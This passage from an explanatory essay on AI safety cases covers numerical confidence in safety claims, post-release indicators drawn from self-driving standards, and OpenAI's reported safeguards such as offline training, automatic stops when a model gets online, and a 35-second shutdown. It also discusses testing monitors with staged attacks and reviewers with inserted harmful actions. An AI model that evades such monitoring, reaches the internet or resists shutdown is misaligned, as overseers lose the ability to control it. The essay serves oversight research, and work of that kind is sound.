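A phrase such as "high confidence" can hide a large disagreement, since one executive may take it to mean 80% and another 99.9%. Numbers also help a developer decide what to work on. In the seven-day example, raising confidence in monitoring from 0.6 to 0.8 increases the overall result by a third, while raising confidence in the revision process from 0.9 to 1 increases it by only a ninth. The developer should therefore improve monitoring first, and this holds even if all the figures are somewhat wrong. Goemans and colleagues, who rejected a numerical risk target, still suggest that assigning probabilities to claims might make safety cases more accurate.

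People can also learn from probabilities that turn out to be wrong. If a developer assigns 90% to each of 100 claims and only 70 prove true, it has been overconfident and can correct for that next time. But this works only for claims that are soon shown to be true or false, and nobody can build a track record of predicting whether a model will cause a catastrophe.

Safety engineers are mostly sceptical of numerical confidence. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed it negatively and only one positively. Some doubted that a single number could reliably represent qualitative evidence. An earlier review by Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway found that people who proposed methods for quantifying confidence usually illustrated them with examples instead of testing them, and that some methods gave implausible results. Even Bloomfield and Rushby say that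 the values from their own method mean little in absolute terms and are better used for comparisons.

The sceptics are right that confidence should not be used as a pass mark. A rule that required 95% confidence would reward developers for optimistic estimates and short arguments, and regulators would have no independent way to check the figure. Numbers are still useful inside a safety case, mainly to show which doubts matter most. A developer could publish the probability for each claim, who assigned it and the strongest objection to it, without multiplying the probabilities together.

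### Indicators after release

Some claims in a safety case can become false after release, because attackers learn and people find new uses for a model. Feakins and colleagues stress that in other industries a safety case covers a system's whole life, from design to retirement. They criticise AI safety cases for concentrating on release.

UL 4600, an American safety standard for self-driving vehicles first published in 2020, deals with this through safety performance indicators. Each indicator links a measurement to a claim in the safety case and sets a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt. If the claim is that a car keeps a safe distance from cyclists, the indicator could be how often it passes within a metre of one. The company can then correct the fault, or the claim, before a collision.

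Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed in 2024 that AI developers do the same. Software would link the claims in a safety case to current data and flag any claim that a change had put in doubt, so the developer could continually revise the case. This would fit Goemans and colleagues' template, which already requires monitoring and a procedure for revision.

It can be difficult to choose an indicator for a claim such as "monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day". The number of attacks that the developer detected late can mislead, because it leaves out attacks that nobody ever detects. A developer with poor monitoring could therefore have a perfect record. Staged attacks would provide a better indicator. If a red team carries out 50 and monitoring catches 45 within a day, the claim is false, and the developer also has a rough estimate of the share of attacks it misses.

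California's disengagement counts are a well-known example of an indicator that people took for a measure of safety. State rules from 2014 required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report each year how often the software failed or the human driver had to take over for safety. Journalists and companies used these reports to compile rankings by miles driven per disengagement.

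The number of disengagements depends on the test roads and the drivers' instructions as well as on how safe the car is. Suppose two companies test identical cars for 100,000 miles each. The first uses quiet suburban roads, tells its drivers to wait as long as they safely can before taking over, and reports five disengagements. The second uses a busy city centre, tells its drivers to take over at the first doubt, and reports 100. The first company's result appears 20 times better, even though the cars are identical. The second company may well learn more from its tests and put fewer people at risk.

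Treating the count as a target could make testing more dangerous, because the easiest way to improve it is to discourage drivers from intervening. This would be another example of Campbell's law. The reports also covered only testing, not cars in commercial service. In 2025, California's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed replacing the counts with reports on more specific events, such as system failures. That should help, because these reports would depend less on how cautious the driver is.

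AI developers could easily repeat the mistake. For instance, the number of times a human stops an AI agent might fall because the agent has become safer, because its tasks have become easier, or because people have stopped watching closely. To interpret the number, a developer would need to record how many actions people review and occasionally insert a harmful one to see whether the reviewers notice.

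### What OpenAI has put a number on

OpenAI now says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), the company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

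OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards during research, internal use and public release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, OpenAI trains models without an internet connection, and a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has got online. The clearest figure in the document is for research jobs, where OpenAI can also stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so.

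The 35 seconds is a good indicator of how quickly the model shuts down after somebody gives the order, because anyone with access can time it. But if the automatic monitoring misses a problem and staff take six hours to notice it, the model will have been running for six hours and 35 seconds. The time limit also doesn't measure how likely the shutdown is to work. By the 3/n rule, OpenAI would need about 300 successful drills in a row to show with 95% confidence that the shutdown fails less than 1% of the time, and the drills would have to resemble a real emergency.
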